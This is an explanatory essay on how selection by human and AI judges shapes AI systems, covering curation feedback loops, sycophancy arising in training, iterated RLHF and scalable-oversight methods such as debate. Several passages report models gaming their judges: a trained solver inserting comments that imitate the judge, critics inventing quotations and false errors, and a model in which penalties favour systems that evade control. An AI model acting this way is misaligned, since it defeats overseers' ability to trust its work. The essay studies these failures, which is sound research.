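In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used judges who had nearly everything that hurried evaluators lack. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and had an AI agent, a system that works through long tasks by itself, try to answer each one. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

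The agents ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, but the researchers who reviewed them rejected both. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, and rated their confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which its reviewer called a "proof by example" fallacy. The other reviewer found the choice of experiments bizarre and said the conclusions seemed fitted to the results.

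The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have favoured their own approach to the question. But their objections were specific, which makes prejudice alone a less likely explanation. AI reviewers had also raised many of the same points, and the agents' own internal reviewer never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove the AI reviewers could recognise good work, because they had only bad papers to assess. The same caution applies to the human experts, who recognised two weak papers as weak but were not tested on whether they would catch a single hidden error in a strong one.

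Such reviews take days of an expert's time, which conferences cannot offer for every submission. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees assess the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers may have only a few hours and little experience with the topic, and NeurIPS does not expect them to verify every line.

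Noisy review also rewards submitting many papers. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, someone who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. A developer who reports only the acceptance can make a poor system look like a capable researcher.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

People who expect human judges to keep up with AI often point out that checking is easier than producing. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 83 by 97 to confirm the answer. AI reviewers identified faults in the agents' papers that the agents never fixed, which is some evidence that checking is also easier in research.

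Approving a program is harder than rejecting it, because the evaluator has to rule out every fault rather than find one. Suppose a dosing program fails for one patient in 1,000. A test on 100 random patients will miss the fault 90% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires about 3,000 patients. Writing a correct program might well be quicker than testing one that thoroughly.

Checking work can also take too much time even when it is easier than doing the work. Suppose a change to a program takes five hours to write and one to review. A team with 400 working hours a week can complete about 67 changes and spends a sixth of its time on review. If AI cuts the writing to half an hour, the team could complete about 267 changes, but it would spend two-thirds of its time reviewing them. Teams that won't accept this have to review less carefully, merge fewer changes or let machines do the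 reviewing. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly had machines do the reviewing.

Judges have to decide on some work before anyone can check it. If a dosing program slowly damages patients' kidneys, the harm may take ten years to appear, and a reviewer with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of the code could still miss it.

Selection makes checking harder over time. Wen and colleagues' evaluators caught 70% of the wrong programs before the model was trained and 52% afterwards, on the same problems and with the same ten minutes. A check that catches the first generation's mistakes may not catch those of later generations, which inherit the mistakes it missed. The proof checker Lean is less vulnerable because it rejects an invalid step however many times a model tries it. But if a model also writes the formal statements, selection can favour statements that are easy to prove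 and easy to misread.

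## Models retrained on outputs people chose, 2024 to 2026

InstructGPT went through roughly one generation of selection. Later models may go through many, because developers train them partly on text and pictures from the web, where people post the outputs they liked best from earlier models. Researchers call this selection *curation*. Users who do it act as breeders, whether or not they know that a later model will learn from their choices.

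### One picture out of four

Midjourney, an image generator, produces four pictures for each request, and the user can enlarge a favourite. JourneyDB, a dataset of AI images, contains only pictures that users enlarged. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if developers keep retraining a model on images that people chose.

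They assumed that a user who sees $K$ pictures picks the picture $x_k$ with probability

$$P(x_k) = \frac{e^{r(x_k)}}{e^{r(x_1)} + \dots + e^{r(x_K)}}$$

where $r$ is the picture's reward, a measure of how much people like it. With two pictures, this is the formula that reward models use for comparisons. In the simplest version, the next model trains only on the picks and reproduces their mix exactly. If users choose from a very large set, the share $p_t(x)$ of each output $x$ then changes from one round to the next according to

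$$p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathrm{E}_t(e^{r})}$$

The fraction is the output's relative fitness in the Price equation. A reward gap of 0.69 gives one output twice the fitness of another, because $e^{0.69}$ is about 2. Suppose a model draws equal numbers of ornate and plain pictures, and the ornate ones have this advantage. The odds of an ornate picture double every round, from 1 to 1 at the start to 1,024 to 1 after ten rounds. With smaller sets of pictures, the odds grow more slowly, but the outcome is the same.

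| Pictures per choice | Ornate share after one round | Odds of ornate to plain after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58% | 42 to 1 |
| 4 | 63% | About 240 to 1 |
| Very many | 67% | 1,024 to 1 |

The users in this example have only a mild preference. If offered one picture of each kind, they would choose the plain one a third of the time. But after ten rounds of retraining on the pictures users choose from sets of four, the model almost never generates a plain one.

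Ferbach and colleagues also showed that curation is a form of RLHF. Ideal RLHF with a penalty of $\beta$ for moving away from the original model multiplies the original share of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant. Each round of curation from large sets multiplies it by $e^{r}$, so $t$ rounds multiply it by $e^{tr}$, which matches RLHF when $\beta = 1/t$. Ten rounds of curation therefore change a model as much as one RLHF run with $\beta = 0.1$, even if nobody fitted a reward model or decided how far the model should move.

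### Higher reward, less variety

The average reward rises fastest while the outputs still vary. Ferbach and colleagues proved a minimum for each round's gain:

$$\mathrm{E}_{t+1}(e^{r}) \;\ge\; \mathrm{E}_t(e^{r}) + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t(e^{r})}{e^{r_*}}$$

Here $r_*$ is the highest reward the original model could reach. They describe this as reward rising in proportion to its variance, but it is a lower bound, and it applies to the average of $e^r$, not $r$ itself. As the rounds continue, the average approaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

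If plain pictures have a reward of 0 in the example, $e^r$ is 1 for a plain picture and 2 for an ornate one. The average of $e^r$ starts at 1.5 and its variance at 0.25. With very large choice sets, the first round raises the average by 0.17. After ten rounds, only about one picture in a thousand is plain, and the next round raises the average by just 0.0005. This model of curation has no mutation to restore variety, as a breeder's herd does, so it can only make existing kinds of output more or less common.

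Curation leaves the relative proportions of equally rewarded outputs unchanged, so it can't remove faults that nobody sees. "Optimize" in the title of Ferbach and colleagues' paper therefore refers to the score that judges' choices reflect, not to true quality.

The researchers tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. An image classifier stood in for the human judge. In each round the model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500 and retrained the model on those. When the classifier rewarded resemblance to an aeroplane, almost all the generated images were of aeroplanes by the tenth round.

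A second reward was higher for images that the classifier could confidently place in any category. But the classifier was more confident about some categories than others, and those crowded out the rest. The lost variety was a correlated response to selection for clear images, and a human judge who preferred clear pictures might have caused a similar loss.

### Adding real data

Ferbach and colleagues found that mixing real photographs into every round prevented this. In their test with about two real images for each curated one, the ten categories stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

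The effect is easy to calculate for the ornate and plain pictures. Suppose half the real pictures are ornate and users choose from very large sets.

| Share of real data in each round | Ornate pictures in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 64% |
| 90% | 52% |

Real data counteracts the pull of people's choices until the two balance, much as survival counteracts the preference for long tails in widowbirds. Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of $e^r$ stays above its starting level in such a mixture, and that the model can move only a limited distance if curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training data. For a site that shows four pictures at a time, that means less than a quarter. A developer who collects pictures from the web and can't tell which are real won't know whether the mixture meets that condition.

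### When tastes follow the output

The model so far assumes that people's tastes never change. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users gradually come to like whatever the model shows them. They describe each output by a list of features, $\varphi(x)$, and the users' shared taste by a list of weights on those features, $w$. The reward of an output is the match between the two, $r_t(x) = w_t \cdot \varphi(x)$. In slightly different notation, and with very large choice sets, the two update rules are

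$$p_{t+1}(x) = (1-m)\,p_{\text{ref}}(x) + m\,p_t(x)\,\frac{e^{\tau r_t(x)}}{Z_t}$$

$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,\bar\varphi_{t+1}$$

The first rule describes curation with real, or *reference*, data mixed in. Here $m$ is the share of curated outputs, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the mix of reference data, $\tau$ measures how sharply users distinguish between outputs, and $Z_t$ makes the shares add up to 1. In the second rule, taste moves a fraction $a$ of the way towards $\bar\varphi_{t+1}$, the average features of the new model's output.

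When users' tastes shift toward what they see, a small early lead can decide which style takes over. Suppose a model draws 55% ornate and 45% plain pictures, users have no preference between them, and the next model trains only on the pictures they pick. If tastes are fixed, the mix stays the same. But if tastes move a tenth of the way toward what users see each round ($a = 0.1$, $\tau = 1$), users start to favour ornate pictures slightly, and the ornate share reaches 67% after ten rounds and 97% after twenty. If the model had started with 55% plain pictures, plain ones would have taken over instead. In both cases users end up liking what they get, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal a problem.

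Wei and colleagues proved that, without reference data, the system can settle on any single output. For outputs whose features have nothing in common, their proof guarantees lock-in only once one output has at least 87.5% of the total and users' tastes are already close to it. Lock-in from a small lead, as in the example, can happen in the model, but the proof does not cover it.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10 images, and a classifier again simulated the users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the output rose from about 10% to more than 95% in 20 rounds. Cats came to dominate if the initial preference was for cats. When 90% of each round's training data was real images, the categories stayed close to equal with either initial preference.

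This experiment is weak evidence about drifting taste, because the simulated users began with a complete preference for one category. Ferbach and colleagues' model, which keeps tastes fixed, predicts the same takeover. Taste moved by only 1% of the gap in each round, or at most 18% over the whole run, and Wei and colleagues report that changing this rate barely changed the outcome. A better test would start with indifferent users and a model whose outputs were slightly uneven across categories.

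The researchers also tried a second image generator and GPT-2, an old language model, which they retrained on news articles in four categories. They report that the text experiment agreed with the theory too. They simulated the users in all of these tests.

### How much reference data is enough

Wei and colleagues proved that with enough reference data, the system always settles in the same place, whatever the initial tastes. But the proof covers the worst case and requires an enormous amount of reference data. At the sharpness used in their experiments ($\tau = 5$), curated outputs could make up only about one part in ten billion of the data. The experiment with 10% curated images still worked, so the real threshold must be far less strict, at least for those images.

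In the example of ornate and plain pictures, the two kinds return to balance if the reference data is evenly split between them and makes up more than a third of each round. If users pick what they like as reliably as those in the experiments did, that threshold rises to 71%, because more reference data is needed to keep their choices from compounding over successive rounds.

Wei and colleagues also designed reference data to protect particular categories at the lowest cost. They wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks to each remain at least 8% of the output, and assumed that images of these four categories were expensive to collect.

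| Reference data | Share of each round | Cost | Lowest protected category after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories equally | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| All categories equally | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met the target using a third less than the equal mix that also met it. People still have to decide in advance what to protect, and if they have already come to prefer the kind of output the model produces, they may not miss what has been lost.

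### Compared with runaway selection

In Wei and colleagues' model, exposure links taste to output, whereas Fisher and Lande relied on inheritance. As in Lande's unstable case, the outcome depends on the starting point, so either ornate or plain pictures can win, and the winner need not be better in any way.

The main difference is that the output can't become more extreme. The model has a fixed set of outputs, and curation changes only how common each one is, as in Kirkpatrick's model with a single gene for the ornament. Taste also moves only part of the way towards the current output. The process therefore ends in uniformity, while a true runaway would keep producing pictures more ornate than any before. A real image generator might do this, since it can combine features in new ways, but neither theory covers that case.

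### Evidence that AI output changes people

Wei and colleagues cite three studies to support the assumption that people's tastes change. The first found that writing with a language model changes the tone, vocabulary and meaning of people's text. The second found that people who used a biased AI writing assistant shifted their opinions on the topic they were writing about. The third, by Doshi and Hauser, found that AI assistance made people's creative work more alike. Cheng and colleagues' experiments with sycophantic answers also suggest that tastes change.

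These studies show that AI output can change what people write and believe. For the theory to hold, people who see more of a style must come to prefer it, and this must continue from one model to the next. None of the studies followed people's preferences through several generations of a model, so they can't rule out that people get bored with a common style instead.

AI output can also return to training data without anyone choosing it for quality. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) gives the example of "Sydney", a distinct personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Sydney became part of general culture and of later models' training data. A few lines of prompting are enough to make other companies' models, such as Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly. This one case doesn't show how often this happens, but a trait can evidently spread because people find it worth talking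 about, even if they would not want it in a product.

### Traits that nobody rewarded

Curation can go wrong because of what people like. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) tested whether a judge who always knew the right answer would avoid the problem, using a reward that depended only on correctness, with no human approval involved.

Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, was trained on multiple-choice arithmetic questions with four options. Except in a control version, each prompt also mentioned an answer that another person had suggested. These suggestions were correct 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the version. The model was rewarded for choosing the correct option, whether or not it matched the suggestion. Each version had three runs of 100 updates. Each update used 16 new questions, and the model answered each question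 eight times.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers asked the model 512 other questions, each in two prompts that suggested different wrong answers. The score was how much more often the model chose a wrong answer when the prompt suggested it than when the prompt suggested the other one. A model that ignores suggestions scores 0, and one that always follows them scores 1.

Models trained on suggestions that were correct at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. In the control and the versions where 10% or 25% of suggestions were correct, wrong suggestions had almost no effect by the end. A random answer would be right 25% of the time, so agreeing with suggestions helped only in the versions that produced sycophancy. In the 50% version, a model that always agreed would earn the reward twice as often as one that guessed.

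Soubki and colleagues call this *trait hitchhiking*, meaning that training strengthens or weakens a trait that the reward does not explicitly target. They compare it to the changes in Belyaev's foxes, a disputed case. The comparison is also loose, because floppy ears did not make a fox tamer, whereas agreeing with suggestions helped the language model earn its reward.

A simulation in the same paper is a closer parallel to the foxes. The researchers made up 8,192 prompt-and-answer pairs and gave some of them a trait that had no effect on the reward. The trait spread during training when they placed it more often on good answers, and declined when they placed it more often on bad ones. In a third experiment, they tracked 15 internal features of a language model as it learned to solve arithmetic word problems. In general, features associated with correct answers at the start grew stronger and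 those associated with wrong answers weakened. Most of this change happened in the first three to five of 20 updates, but the model's arithmetic kept improving.

The researchers used the Price equation to add up the changes, and the total for sycophancy came within 0.033 of the measured value. This confirms that they can estimate the selection term accurately from samples. They point out that this isn't a forecast, because the calculation needs the model from both before and after each update.

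In terms of the score model, this judge had a $c$ of 1 and no noise, yet the training still produced a trait that nobody wanted. Better judges can't fix this, because the trait came from questions that made agreement a good guide to the right answer. Developers would have to change the questions so that training no longer rewards agreement, as in the 25% version, or subtract a penalty for the trait, which Soubki and colleagues suggest but did not test. Both remedies require someone to suspect the trait first.

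### When repeated rounds help

Some experiments with repeated rounds show no decline. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four successive rounds of RLHF. In each round they collected new comparisons of the latest model's answers, trained a new reward model on them and trained the language model again. A large reward model took the place of the human judge, as in earlier research on overoptimisation.

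The fitness signal improved over the rounds, with the small reward models agreeing more closely with the large one and overoptimisation shrinking. In the first round, the true score fell below zero once the model had moved far enough from the original, but in the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances with the better methods. The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained with every method the researchers tried.

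Two choices made a large difference. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest comparisons or a sample of the same size. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was safest, since only the judgements carried over. Models that continued from the latest version did not recover from the damage of earlier rounds. Models that started partway between the previous round's starting point and its result improved steadily but did not catch up with those restarted from the original.

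The experiment is good evidence that repetition alone does not make a fitness signal less reliable. Fresh comparisons kept the reward model up to date with the new kinds of answer that training produced. But the experiment used a large reward model in place of human judges, so it leaves out the errors people would add when they get tired, change their tastes or face answers they aren't competent to judge.

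Even the best methods might work less well when the judges are people. Old comparisons are useful if the judges' standards stay the same, but if tastes have changed, those comparisons pull the reward model towards preferences that people no longer hold. That could be a benefit if the earlier taste was sounder. Restarting from the original model also stops each model from inheriting from the last, which is the process Ferbach and colleagues study, but a developer who trains on web data can't fully restart because the web already contains earlier models' outputs.

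### Whether AI is a domesticated species

Researchers disagree about whether selection will make AI systems dangerous or tame. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition between companies and between countries already subjects AI to natural selection. *The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) quotes his prediction that the most effective AI agents "will tend to be deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints."

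Boudry, a philosopher, replies that AI is domesticated. Biologists call an animal domesticated when people control its reproduction, and people decide which AI models to develop and release. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, yet most breeds are friendly because breeders removed aggressive animals. Boudry expects the same of AI, since customers, companies and even hostile governments want systems that obey them. In the academic version, also called *The Selfish Machine*, he and Simon Friederich argue that evolution becomes less typically Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of it.

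Boudry accepts that AI systems could become dangerous if they had to compete without human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. They want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. The two sides agree on much of the theory but disagree about whether competition will lead people to give up control.

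In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) is more optimistic than Boudry. He argues that language models have no drive to survive or dominate, because they did not evolve as organisms that must stay alive, and that their goals come from users' prompts. But a trait can spread through selection without any drive behind it, and the arithmetic model did not need a drive for approval to become sycophantic.

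Domestication is also a weaker reassurance than Boudry suggests. Breeders fully controlled the reproduction of bulldogs and show cattle, yet they produced bulldogs with blocked airways and cattle with the dwarf gene. Boudry himself quotes Darwin's remark that people can act only on visible traits, so controlling reproduction gives people the traits they can see and reward. For AI, that predicts friendliness, but also flattery and faults that users don't notice.

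His comparison with aviation has the same weakness. He argues that airlines became safer because passengers demanded it and would abandon a dangerous company. Passengers can do this because everyone hears about a plane crash. A patient who gets a slightly wrong dose from a program may never find out, so the company that sold the program loses no customers.

Lo and Zhao (2026) model this condition mathematically in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, AI systems can spend resources on helping people or copying themselves. Copies of one system share software and hardware, so they can all fail together, and people then choose which systems to restore. Selection can favour helpfulness if people mostly restore the systems that helped them. But if people's accuracy in telling helpful systems from the rest falls below a certain level, selection favours no helpfulness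 at all. The same happens if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves, however accurate people are.

Human judges may also become less accurate because evaluating AI takes effort, and people who skip it still benefit from other people's evaluations. In the model, selection can then favour people who don't evaluate, and as they become more common, AI systems gain less from helping.

Harsher penalties don't necessarily make up for poor evaluation, and Lo and Zhao found that they can favour systems that merely appear to comply or that evade control. Suppose a system loses 3 units of growth by genuinely complying, or 5 units by evading control and so avoiding all penalties. Evaluators wrongly penalise 10% of compliant systems and catch 60% of openly selfish ones. Compliant systems then lose the least growth on average only if the penalty is between 6 and 20 units. Below 6, openly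 selfish systems lose less, and above 20, evasive ones do. More accurate evaluators would widen that range. If they never penalised a compliant system by mistake, compliant systems would lose less growth than evasive ones at any penalty.

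## Scalable oversight as a repair for failing judges, 2018 to 2026

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favours helpful AI systems only while people can tell them from the rest. *Scalable oversight* is a group of methods that help people, usually with AI assistance, to judge AI work they could not judge reliably alone. In the score model, such help would raise $c$, the share of true quality that a judge can see. Researchers proposed three of the main methods in 2018 and have since tested them, sometimes with human judges but more often with weak AI models in their place.

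### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner and penalizes the loser.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) gives an example in which one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and another recommends Bali. The system arguing for Alaska objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and its opponent replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought of the passport, but can assess each point once a debater raises it.

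Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, each system does best by being truthful, because its opponent would expose a false claim. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiments to test this assumption, which they say may hold for some kinds of task and not others.

A short debate can settle a question that would take a person years to answer alone. Suppose a system claims that a dosing program made 40 errors in 1,048,576 recorded cases, and its opponent disputes the total. The system must give a separate count for each half of the records, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to 40. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is also wrong, and the opponent picks that half. After 20 halvings they disagree about a single case, which the judge can look up.

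Irving and colleagues extended this idea with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They replaced the human judge with a fast computer program, which can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. If the program judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The proof assumes that the judge never misjudges the last step.

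In the original theory, the honest debater could also need an impossible amount of computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if a dishonest one uses exponentially many. For a problem of size 50, the honest debater might need 50² (2,500) steps while the dishonest one uses 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion).

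In the 2018 experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. When two competing systems chose the pixels, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The rules prevented the systems from revealing false pixels, but in a verbal debate a system can make false statements, which the judge has to notice.

### Dividing a task into parts

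*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed *iterated amplification*. A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives these to several copies of an AI model, and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Once it has improved, the person can use it to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. To save the person effort, a second model learns to imitate how they divide questions and combine answers.

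The method assumes that a person coordinating several copies does at least slightly better than one copy working alone. For example, to compare two designs for a city's transport system, the person might ask separately about cost, usefulness and risks. The question about cost can then be split into questions about construction, maintenance and disruption.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial problems, such as finding where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied up to 63 times. Forty shuffles are the same as 20 done twice, so each question can be divided into easier ones. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to divide a question, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. But a fixed program did the dividing, so the experiment did not test whether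 people can usefully divide real problems.

Accuracy also fell slightly with each level of division, because a correct answer depends on several correct answers from the level below. If every answer combined two others and the simplest answers were right 99% of the time, answers five levels up would be right 72% of the time.

*Recursive reward modelling*, described by Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, divides the judging instead. People first train AI assistants on tasks simple enough to judge unaided. The assistants then help people evaluate a more capable system, which can later help evaluate another. For instance, a person training a system to write novels could use assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow how the characters develop.

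This method needs evaluation to be easier than production at every stage, and it needs a complete list of what to evaluate. Leike and colleagues warn that if nobody assesses some aspect of the result, a system may change it in an arbitrary direction. They therefore suggest having one AI system propose the criteria and another look for omissions.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some of the parts may need expert judgement too. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI system is scheming, or secretly working against its developers. A mistake about that one experiment can invalidate any conclusion that depends on it. Dividing the work still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody yet knows how often that is true of research.

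### Written critiques

An AI model can also list the faults it finds. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports that labelers, the people paid to assess answers, found more flaws when they could read a model's critiques. The increase was largest for minor flaws, but labelers also found more major and critical ones, and they rated the answers lower. They took about as long as they did without critiques, apart from a little extra time to write up the additional flaws.

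Finding more flaws in the same time should help with fatigue, though the experiment did not measure whether labelers made fewer mistakes late in a session. Labelers edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The critiques may have been good, or labelers may have accepted them too readily, as some of Kamalian and colleagues' users seem to have done with predicted ratings.

A critic saves the most work when it raises few false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 dosing programs are faulty, and a critic flags eight of them and 18 of the sound ones. A reviewer who examines only the flagged programs has 26 to check instead of 100, but will miss two faulty programs. If the critic flagged half of the sound programs, the reviewer would have 53 to check and would still miss the same number.

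In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT so that researchers would know what a critic should find. Contractors also recorded whether each critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or trivial complaints. A critique that finds a serious bug and invents another may still be more useful than one that correctly identifies two trivial problems, but the reviewer has to work out which bug is real.

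### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training leaves the judge's limits in place and aims to produce a model that outperforms the judge. A weak model stands in for the human and labels examples, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) explains the hope that the strong model is already capable of the task, so the labels only need to bring out that ability. The strong model's answers should then differ from the weak model's when the latter are wrong.

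Whether a student model can learn the correct rule from a teacher that makes mistakes depends on the kind of mistakes. Suppose the teacher mislabels 20% of dosing programs at random. The rule "accurate programs are safe" fits 80% of the labels, and no simple rule fits the random mistakes, so the student may learn the correct rule. If the teacher instead approves every program with a polished display, the rule "accurate or polished programs are safe" fits all the labels, and a student that learns perfectly from them will copy the teacher's mistake.

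*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports this account with proofs and small experiments. It finds that a strong model trained on a weak teacher's labels is limited mainly by the teacher's quality and the training objective, and that too much training on those labels makes the strong model absorb their errors.

### Trials with human judges

Researchers can't directly test whether people could supervise an AI system more capable than any expert, because nobody could mark the results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) used a substitute called *sandwiching*, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. The model is better at the task than the participants but worse than experts, whose answers serve as the standard. On two hard question-answering tasks, participants who chatted with an unreliable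 AI assistant did better than either they or the assistant had done alone. This showed that people can get useful help from a model they can't fully trust, but nobody had trained that model to win their approval.

Earlier trials of debate had mixed results, according to a review by Carro, Mester and colleagues in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Short debates about a long passage did not help judges in 2022. Debate worked better in 2023, when debaters could quote from a passage that the judge could not see. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) gave AI debaters the same advantage. The debates helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

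*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weak AI models as judges. It compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single system argues for one answer. When the consultant was randomly assigned a right or wrong answer, debate gave better results on every type of task. But Carro and colleagues report that where debaters had no hidden passage to quote, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The clearest early gains therefore came from giving judges access to facts, which is easier than making up for a lack of expertise.

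Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people. The debates covered little-known scientific and technological subjects, such as mirror life, and Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words. Judges chose between a true and a false claim before and after reading the debate. About half started with a correct general belief about the subject.

| Condition | Correct before | Correct after |
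|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, one judge | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, judge then asked about a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements with one judge and with weighted voting were statistically significant, but the evidence is weaker than the 16-point gain for single judges suggests. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, and with so few, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing. The group also started unusually low, so if its members had guessed again, the expected rise to 50% would account for more than half of the gain.

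Voting worked best, and discussion among the judges after they had read a debate added nothing. Confidence was also informative. Judgements made with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style could mislead judges. They generated 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on an early claim. The 369 participants each judged one debate and earned a bonus for a correct verdict.

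These styles moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 14.2 points, and the study was too small to establish an effect for any one style. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary arguments may be less misleading. But training selects in a similar way, because it strengthens whatever wins. A shift of 8.6 points towards the false side would reduce Carro and colleagues' 57.6% to 49%. If both sides used the same styles equally well, the effects might cancel out.

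### Training against the judge

A judge who does well in a single trial may still fail once a model has trained to win that judge's approval. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether each final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model also learned to write critiques of the solutions and received a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution. The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress and to train a comparison model.

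| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with the correct answer | 77.3% |

Without critiques, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, as earlier researchers had found with reward models. The model learned to insert comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and nearly all its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With critiques, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the 2-point difference in the table, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

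The critic could mislead the judge too. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critiques grew longer and won almost every time. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics invented quotations and claimed that correct solutions contained errors. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think debate training without such restrictions will probably teach models to fool the judge.

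When the judge had to choose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. Pairwise choice is less tiring for people, but it gives no protection if the judge prefers the better-looking mistake.

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026, with a less encouraging result. Kenton and colleagues report that solutions improved, but critics increasingly won with spurious objections. That model could already solve most of its problems at the start, which may explain the difference. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) used debate to label answers for training. According to Carro and colleagues, debate was useful only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

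### What AI judges do to noise

AI judges don't get tired, and some are less noisy than people. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs of AI systems for which human voters had a clear favourite. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reliably identified that favourite from 25 verdicts in 22 of the pairs, while human votes needed samples of 50 or more for eight pairs. But Claude Opus 5.5 never matched the human result in eight pairs, and GPT-6 Luna never matched it in 16, however many of the available verdicts the researchers used. Noise alone doesn't explain these disagreements, though people may sometimes have preferred the worse system.

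Adding AI judges helps less than adding people with independent opinions. If $\rho$ is the correlation between judges' errors, $n$ judges reduce random error only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

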